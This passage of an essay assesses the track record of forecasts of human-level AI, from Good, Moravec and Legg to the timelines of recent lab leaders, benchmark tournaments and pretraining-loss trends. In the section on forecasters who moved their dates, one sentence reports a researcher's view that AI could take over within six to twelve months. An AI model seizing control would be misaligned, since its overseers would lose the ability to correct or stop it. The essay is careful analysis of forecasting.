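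The calculation gives a date for the hardware but not for the program. Moravec expected the programs to follow as researchers got faster machines. Armstrong and colleagues think most such forecasts make the same hidden assumption, that steady work will be enough once the computers are fast enough.

Moravec's earlier figures show how much hardware forecasts depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In his 1988 book, he put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and desktop machines by 2030. In 2009, two high-end graphics cards in an ordinary PC could do about 10¹³ calculations a second, according to Shane Legg's blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. IBM was then preparing a supercomputer two thousand times faster. By this estimate, the desktop hardware had arrived 21 years early, but nobody had a program that could make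 it think like a person.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good reasoned about brains and machines before there was a well-known trend to extrapolate. In 1962 he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then be mostly a matter of expense, and that people could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

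I. J. Good could estimate what a larger artificial brain would cost, but the difficulty was designing a small one, like a lizard's, and no amount of money could solve that.

Three years later Good thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. He also thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once, even though a computer's pulses might be a million times faster than the brain's. He was right about this, since today's AI chips work that way. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he now expected the machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

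His first guess, made in 1959, was a range centered on 1979, 20 years away. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, 24 years away.

### Legg's forecast

Legg wrote his post at the end of 2009, while he was a researcher at University College London and shortly before he co-founded DeepMind. For ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In the post he gave a full probability distribution, in which 2025 was still the most likely year and the mean was 2028. He was 90% sure that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036.

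Legg started with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years, which he extended to 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The best machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. But Legg did not base his AGI date on when computers would reach a particular speed. He thought computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms".

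He expected to find them in neuroscience and machine learning. Neuroscientists had shown that the brain uses reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. The cortex was much harder to understand, so he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning. Most of the others led to little progress, but by 2019 large neural networks trained to predict text were starting to play something like the role he described.

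At the end of 2011 Legg kept his dates and added a nearer target. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic sight, hearing, movement and language abilities, nearly all of them learned. General-purpose models had most of these abilities by about 2023, which gives a delay ratio of 1.5.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
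| Good, 1962 | Machine as able as the best scientists | 1978 | Not met | At least 4.0 |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Not met | At least 1.7 |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Not met | At least 1.6 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second on a desktop | 2030 | Met by 2009 | 0.5 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common | 2038 | Not yet due | None yet |
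| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second in cheap machines | 2020s | Met by about 2022 | 0.8 |
| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁸ calculations a second | 2020 | Met in 2022 | About 1.2 |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AGI | 2028, or 2036 at the latest | Not yet due | None yet |

### Better, or merely later?

These forecasters predicted hardware very well. Good's AGI forecast missed about as badly as the founders' forecasts did. Moravec and Legg look better so far only because they chose later dates, which have not arrived.

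The later years may also have been better founded. Neural networks became powerful only when computing became cheap, so forecasters who tracked computing power were tracking something that did limit AI. In his 2009 post, Legg had already mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors.

Forecasters could have made a rough version of this check in the 1960s. In 1963 Shannon put the brain at ten billion neurons and the largest simulated networks at a few thousand, so the brain was a few million times larger. If computers doubled in capacity every two years, simulated networks would take a little over forty years to reach that size. Nobody knew the rate in 1963, but Gordon Moore published his observation about the growth of computer chips in 1965, two years before Minsky wrote that AI would be substantially solved within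 a generation. Minsky might have answered that intelligence needs far less machinery than the brain contains. In 1961 he had thought it possible that an IBM 704 with more memory would be enough. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

Ray Kurzweil's record also suggests that the trend is more reliable than the person interpreting it. He based his 1999 book largely on the growth of computing, and volunteers who assessed its predictions for 2009 rated them "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil's own reviews gave him much higher scores, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model deserves more trust than his judgement.

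### How far hindsight picks out Legg

Legg's forecast looks good now, which is why people cite it. The best models of December 2026 do much intellectual work better than most people, though they are still less dependable than people at some of it. People disagree about whether that counts as "roughly human level", and Legg predicted that too, writing that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

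But somebody's forecast was bound to look good by chance. If twenty people in 2009 had each picked a random year from 2015 to 2054, on average three or four of them would have come within three years of the right answer, whatever it turned out to be, and the chance that none would have is only about 2%. Others also made forecasts similar to Legg's. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Kurzweil had named 2029, and a reader replied to Legg's post that his own estimate, made in 2008, was for the same year.

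In 2009, the habit of placing AGI about twenty years ahead, which was so wrong in 1960, would have given a date of 2029. Legg's consistency is evidence that he wasn't only following this habit. He named 2025 when it was 25 years away and still named it when it was 16 years away, whereas Good kept moving his date later. Legg was also right about which field would supply the method, when most of the researchers at AGI-09 favoured hybrid designs.

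Legg's confidence is harder to defend. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally well-informed people disagreed, including the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave roughly similar estimates, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. When Kruel interviewed him in 2011, Legg kept 2028 as the even-odds date but gave 2050 as the year by which he was 90% sure.

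## How today's labs' timelines have fared

The leaders of Legg's company, now called Google DeepMind, and of its competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have all said roughly when they expect AGI. Most of those dates are still ahead. The dates of a few shorter forecasts have passed, and these are judged using the same five verdicts as the older forecasts.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

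In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about AI and jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Programmers, he said, would still have to decide what an application was for, how it fitted with other people's code and whether its design was secure.

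Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to be 90% of all code produced, and a photo caption in the same article dropped the "may" and said AI would be writing all code within a year. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, chose a reading more favorable to Amodei and looked only at Anthropic. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a little over seven months after the forecast, put the AI share of merged code at about 50%, after conversations with Anthropic employees. Merged code is code added to a shared codebase, where colleagues may use it or the company may release it. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

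The percentage also depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counts, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, but hardly anyone measures a programmer's output that way.

Amodei defended the forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected more to this defense than to the missed forecast. The defense was a milder version of Simon's in 1998, when Simon called his four ten-year predictions highly successful.

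Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. May 2026 was fourteen months after Amodei spoke and eight months after the later end of his range. The forecast was "not met" as of that count, with a delay ratio of at least 14 ÷ 6 = 2.3. It was probably not met across the whole software industry either, since other companies were unlikely to be ahead of the one that makes Claude.

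Amodei's ratio of 2.3 is slightly worse than the ratio for Minsky's 1967 forecast, but Minsky was off by about three decades and Amodei by roughly a year. Amodei was also right that the share would rise very fast, and a forecast that it would stay near its early 2025 level would have been much further off. Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic would need nine to fifteen months to reach 90%, which may also have been a little too early.

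Redwood Research also tried to measure how bad the error was. If Amodei's best guess was the middle of his range, four and a half months, he was giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. The author, who had expected it to take longer, estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". That is a modest gap, since one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened.

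The forecast that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year can't be scored as right or wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome. Minsky's 1961 remark that machines "may surpass us" can't be scored for the same reason.

Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would have revealed less than it seemed to, because lines of code, like Cyc's assertions, are easy to count but only loosely related to what people wanted from them. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that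 they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

AI has taken over research more slowly than coding. In September 2026, Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic credits Claude with leading only about a quarter of its research and development.

### OpenAI marks its own intern

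In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals on a livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* lists them as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the first goal sound like a prediction when he said, according to The Information, that OpenAI expected to have systems at the level of a research intern by that September.

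On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result itself. It also pointed out that, under this definition, people still have to choose tasks with clear limits and direct the work.

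Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its staff use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the research organisation was running 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though the company had more computing power for them. These are mostly measures of input, like the number of rules in an expert system, and a poor assistant could use just as much computing.

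OpenAI also measured how often its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, as judged by another AI program. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, since a human intern needs correcting too, but it makes it less likely that the system could be left alone with a task lasting several days.

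The verdict is "met on time", because a forecast is scored by what was promised, and OpenAI promised an intern, who would work under supervision. This verdict relies on OpenAI's own account, whereas Japan's ICOT invited outside researchers to evaluate its machines. Some independent evidence suggests that such systems were possible by then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that a rival model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could handle software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, or two working days.

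### Musk and "the end of next year"

Fortune (2024) quoted Musk in April 2024 as guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". When asked that May how long it would be until AGI, he answered, "Next year." Both forecasts were about the field as a whole, and the deadline for both was the end of 2025.

Musk's later statements imply that neither prediction had come true. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), he told xAI's staff in December 2025 that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

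Gary Marcus, who had defended Cyc with Lenat three years earlier, compared the first and last of these forecasts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) and concluded that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. The comparison is a little unfair, because doing every digital task better than people is harder than being smarter than any one person. But the date did keep moving back. It was about 21 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away 29 months later. Legg, by contrast, named the same year for a decade. Marcus offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

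A news item quoted Musk on 22 November 2026 as saying, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." The quotation is third-hand, from a copy of the item that srmanuel (2026) posted on the Free Republic forum under the title *Welcome to the Singularity*. If it is accurate, Musk declared success twelve weeks after predicting superhuman digital work for the end of 2027. In the same item, he welcomed the singularity because of a safety claim about Tesla's driving software. None of this measures intelligence, so it does not change the verdict.

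The table lists the forecasts whose dates have passed. Google DeepMind has no row because its leaders' AGI dates, including Legg's 2028, have not yet arrived.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Not met | At least 1.5 |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | Not met | At least 1.5 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Not met as of May 2026 | At least 2.3 |
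| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Too vague to score | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met on time, by OpenAI's own measurements | 1 |

If the best models of December 2026 qualify as AGI, Musk's two forecasts were "met late", with a ratio of at most about 1.5.

### Forecasts not yet due

| Made | Forecast | Due |
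|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote work | March 2029 at the latest |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI's total "sentient compute" greater than that of all people | 2029 |
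| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |

The last row comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that the AI Futures Project has been grading. According to its summary, the three chief executives all predicted AGI within five years.

Amodei forecast Nobel-level models in two to "maybe four" years, with 70 or 80% confidence. About a quarter of forecasts made at that confidence should fail, so one failure would not by itself show that his confidence was misplaced. Anthropic's early-2027 date, which Redwood Research cites, is at the start of Amodei's range. Redwood's author feared that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the date proved wrong.

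In an interview transcribed as *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said AI had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That would be a small error in a forecast made decades ahead, but it is a large one in a forecast of two to four years. A two-year prediction that slips by two years has a delay ratio of 2.

OpenAI's 2028 goal will be a harder test than its intern goal. Fortune (2026) says the planned researcher could set its own research questions. In September 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced, and the company said people still chose its research priorities. The more favorable figures for the intern concern carrying out instructions, so they are weak evidence about whether a system can set its own research questions.

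### When outsiders expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, four of which concerned AI benchmarks and competitions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

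| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters were surprised four times in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single surprise at 2.3% probability. But the four results are not independent, since one improvement in language models could have produced them all, so the average is better evidence of one large misjudgement than of four. The experts misjudged AI less. They gave the Olympiad outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, a lead of almost two bits, which is larger than the gap between Amodei and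 his critic at Redwood Research.

The forecasters underestimated AI but expected far too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group could beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute attributes part of the program's success to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or things that change slowly. In AI, though, the trend in 2022 was already rapid improvement, and most of the participants had trouble believing it would continue.

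Models have improved quickly on other tests too. According to Anthropic, their scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. Their scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers, rose from roughly 20% to near-perfect in fifteen months.

A fair comparison would need the labs' forecasts on the four questions in the table, but no lab appears to have published odds for them. Amodei recalled in 2025 that in 2019 he and others had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help with programming, converse like people and know as much as people do. If he remembers correctly, they were right when most people were not. Their argument was the scaling hypothesis, that fairly simple programs get better at all kinds of mental work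 when trained with more computing power and more data. But this is a founder's memory of a success, and he gave no document from 2019 to support it. McCarthy and Minsky showed how inaccurate such memories can become.

The two sides' forecasts are most comparable on AGI itself. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Three years later the heads of three labs were predicting AGI by about the same date. The labs had three more years of evidence, so if they turn out to be right, better judgement will be only part of the reason.

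### Outsiders who moved towards the labs

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, when its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. At first, progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and in February 2026 AI Futures measured it at 65% of the predicted pace. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that even this figure overstated progress, because it mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. By the project's own estimate, AI had sped up programmers by only 17% as much as predicted. The labs' revenue was then at 80% of the forecast, and somebody from the project said in a reply on the blog that it had since passed 100%.

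The group's dates also moved back and forth. One milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, in August, made little further change.

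Three months later the forecasts jumped. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with wide uncertainty, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). That put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even in the group's most aggressive model, run less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%.

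Every forecaster in the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a good deal. The term means that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything.

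They got there by several routes:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of their older model that match the new speed-up gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a slower figure for May.

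Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry. They could not reach a firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong, which weakens their forecast because it still uses that model. The agreement between the methods is also less impressive than it looks, because most of them rely on the same recent acceleration, measured largely at one company. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early.

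The same caution applies to the people who changed their minds alongside them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to a METR report. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. They were responding to the same report, so their changes of mind are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Many others were sceptical.

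The AI Futures Project's forecasters are more independent than the labs' chief executives because they have no model to sell. In February they publicly said their own scenario was running late. They have moved their dates both earlier and later as the evidence changed, whereas Good only moved his date later and Musk has mostly done the same.

### Products, benchmarks, money and AGI

The labs have done best on near-term forecasts about their own tools. OpenAI met its intern goal on time, at least by its own definition, and Amodei's forecast about code was off by months but right about a startling change. The builders of Webmind and Cyc, by contrast, were worst at predicting their own systems. This contrast rests on only two forecasts, both about software that the companies use every day and can measure internally.

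There is strong evidence that outsiders underestimated progress on benchmarks, but almost none that the labs predicted it accurately. A lab's forecast of fast progress can't be checked unless it named a test, a score and a date.

The scored forecasts cover economic effects just as little. The labs' revenue exceeded an outside forecast that many people had thought implausibly high, and Amodei recalls predicting billions in revenue. But that revenue is a small part of the economy, and none of the scored forecasts concerns employment or economic growth.

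Predicted dates for AGI have the worst record so far, and both misses are Musk's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have yet to miss an AGI date, because their dates start in 2027.

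## Why the old forecasts missed, and which causes remain

People who distrust the labs' dates for AGI often argue that earlier AGI builders were badly overoptimistic and that the heads of today's labs are the same kind of forecaster, so their dates deserve a heavy discount. This reference-class argument judges a new case by what happened in similar past cases and sets aside the details that make the new one look special. It is a sensible place to start, because builders can always supply such details. In 1957, for example, Simon had a program that proved theorems, and in 2001 Voss explained that hardly anybody had made a proper attempt at AGI.

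The first premise is true of fewer people than the argument requires. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, and some of those worked. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AGI-09 respondents, many of them builders, even predicted that the easier milestones would come later than they did.

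Before deep learning, AGI builders who published dates for their own systems were usually far too optimistic. The heads of today's labs publish such dates too. Whether their forecasts are likely to be too optimistic as well depends on why the earlier builders were wrong and which of those causes remain.

### Success on small problems

Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that attributed many of AI's disappointments to the "first-step fallacy", the belief that a simple program that works is the first step to an intelligent machine. Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions relied on this belief, but extending such programs to harder problems usually took too much computation because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search.

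Deep learning has already made many advances with the same basic method. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon had been doubling every seven months, but for more recent models it doubled about every three and a half. If the method were running into a combinatorial explosion, the doubling time would get longer.

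A benchmark can still be a simplified version of the real problem. METR's *Notes* describe a review of code that AI agents wrote to fix bugs in open-source projects. The code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap in research work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that benchmark scores imply were 33 times as long as those from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google.

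A 33-fold gap does not necessarily refute the labs' forecasts, because it amounts to only about five doublings. If in-house horizons also doubled every three and a half months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. If they doubled every seven months, the lag would be about three years. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the lag will grow too. His evidence includes OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026, a short period for judging a trend.

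So the fallacy persists in a weaker form. Today's systems do much more than toy problems, but someone who forecasts a date for AGI from benchmark results still assumes that AI will be able to do messier work by then.

### Loss as a measure of progress

The symbolic projects had many metrics, but none of them tracked progress towards general intelligence. Chess strength turned out to measure only skill at chess. Counts of rules and percentages of finished code measured effort. Cyc's number of assertions grew, for example, while the predicted date for it to learn by reading kept getting later.

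Today's labs have a better measure, which comes from how they train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers score these predictions. For example, they show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gives to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss would be 0.92 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 40%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0 at 100%.

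In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known scaling laws, in plots that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. The loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). For computing power C, the law is L = a × C^(−b), where researchers estimate the constants a and b from models they have already trained. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so two such increases reduce a loss of 1 to about 0.79.

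A lab can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one before training it. Lenat would have needed a similar curve, such as one showing how much better Cyc learned from text with each tenfold increase in assertions, but he could only guess where the threshold lay.

The law also implies that progress should slow gently if computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, because each tenfold increase lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before. OpenAI's recent record instead shows progress speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed METR's copy of the figures that OpenAI published in November for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. They fitted two straight lines, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by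 about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

AI may have helped OpenAI find better training methods, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model that appeared around the time of the bend in METR's graph. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used it up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts that he is right. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

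Even so, the labs have a trend to argue about, which the symbolic builders never had. They also have an obvious way to test the two explanations, which predict different losses for the next few models.

### Why a lower loss is not a date for AGI

Turning the trend into a date for AGI requires knowing which loss corresponds to AGI. Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's graph, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post that accompanied the graph, came closest to giving a target. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and "further transformative capabilities" should follow at 0.68 to 0.70.

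Starting from 0.76, METR's steep line reaches that window in five to six months, while the older, shallow line takes about three to four years. The date therefore depends heavily on which explanation of the bend is right. Either way, the forecast is only for unspecified "capabilities", so it would be too vague to score.

Loss also leaves out a large part of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

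Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a much later model, yet many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that news outlets had declared scaling dead the previous autumn, and that GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it. OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously.

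Shannon described this kind of mistake in 1963, when he wrote that people extend past trends and so predict faster trains but overlook aeroplanes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a similar case, because their improvement hardly appears on the curve.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists Pachocki's own reservations, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It adds an absurd example, in which a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable.

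Measures of AI progress depend on which abilities someone chose to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on one coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Labs had not focused their training on tests like that one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. Labs now have trends to forecast from, which earlier AGI builders lacked, but they still have to guess what level of measured ability would amount to AGI.

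### Commitment to one design

Symbolic builders changed their systems a great deal but kept their central assumptions. If those assumptions were wrong, improving the details could not have made the forecasts come true on time. Lenat replaced Cyc's whole language but still had people enter knowledge by hand. Goertzel built four systems in turn, all relying on a combination of methods that helped one another.

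In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. They were right about expert systems, but the age of a method is a poor guide to what it can achieve. The basic methods of deep learning were also decades old in 2012, and cheap computing had made them practical too.

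The labs are also all betting on the same method. Pachocki writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from a single, simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that process runs into a limit, the labs would probably all miss their dates. Their agreement on AGI by about 2030 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between builders with different designs would be.

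However, their bet has already survived one setback. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning kept its models improving, and pretraining later recovered. Cyc had no second method to turn to when its first gave disappointing results. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further reinforcement learning and similar training could turn the pretrained models labs already have into a superhuman AI researcher.

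### Underestimating one's own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. People picture the steps they know about and leave out the trouble they can't foresee. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the earliest AI researchers did not know how people think, but most considered this a minor problem they would overcome within a few years.

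Builders tended to expect AGI from their own systems well before they expected it from the field as a whole. The planning fallacy and the need to impress funders fit this pattern equally well, and the record isn't enough to separate the two causes. Webmind's case points slightly more toward the planning fallacy, because the company had money both times its team wrongly thought they had almost finished.

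Deep learning does not remove this tendency. The usual check on it is an outsider's estimate. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That is about four years later than OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, though the two milestones are not identical and Kwa's model came before that year's acceleration.

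The labs could finish early because their own product helps with the work. Lenat had wanted this from EURISKO, but it ran out of discoveries. METR thought such help probably explained most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range for the new pace as 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its coding agents were too weak to have been the reason. Anthropic may have reached the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its speed-up should level off, whereas a speed-up from AI helping with research could continue to grow. A planner who confuses the two will repeat the old forecasters'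 mistake, even with better data.

### Promising in order to raise money

Builders in the 1980s discussed this danger openly. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that AI's new popularity would create romantic expectations and end in another disappointment.

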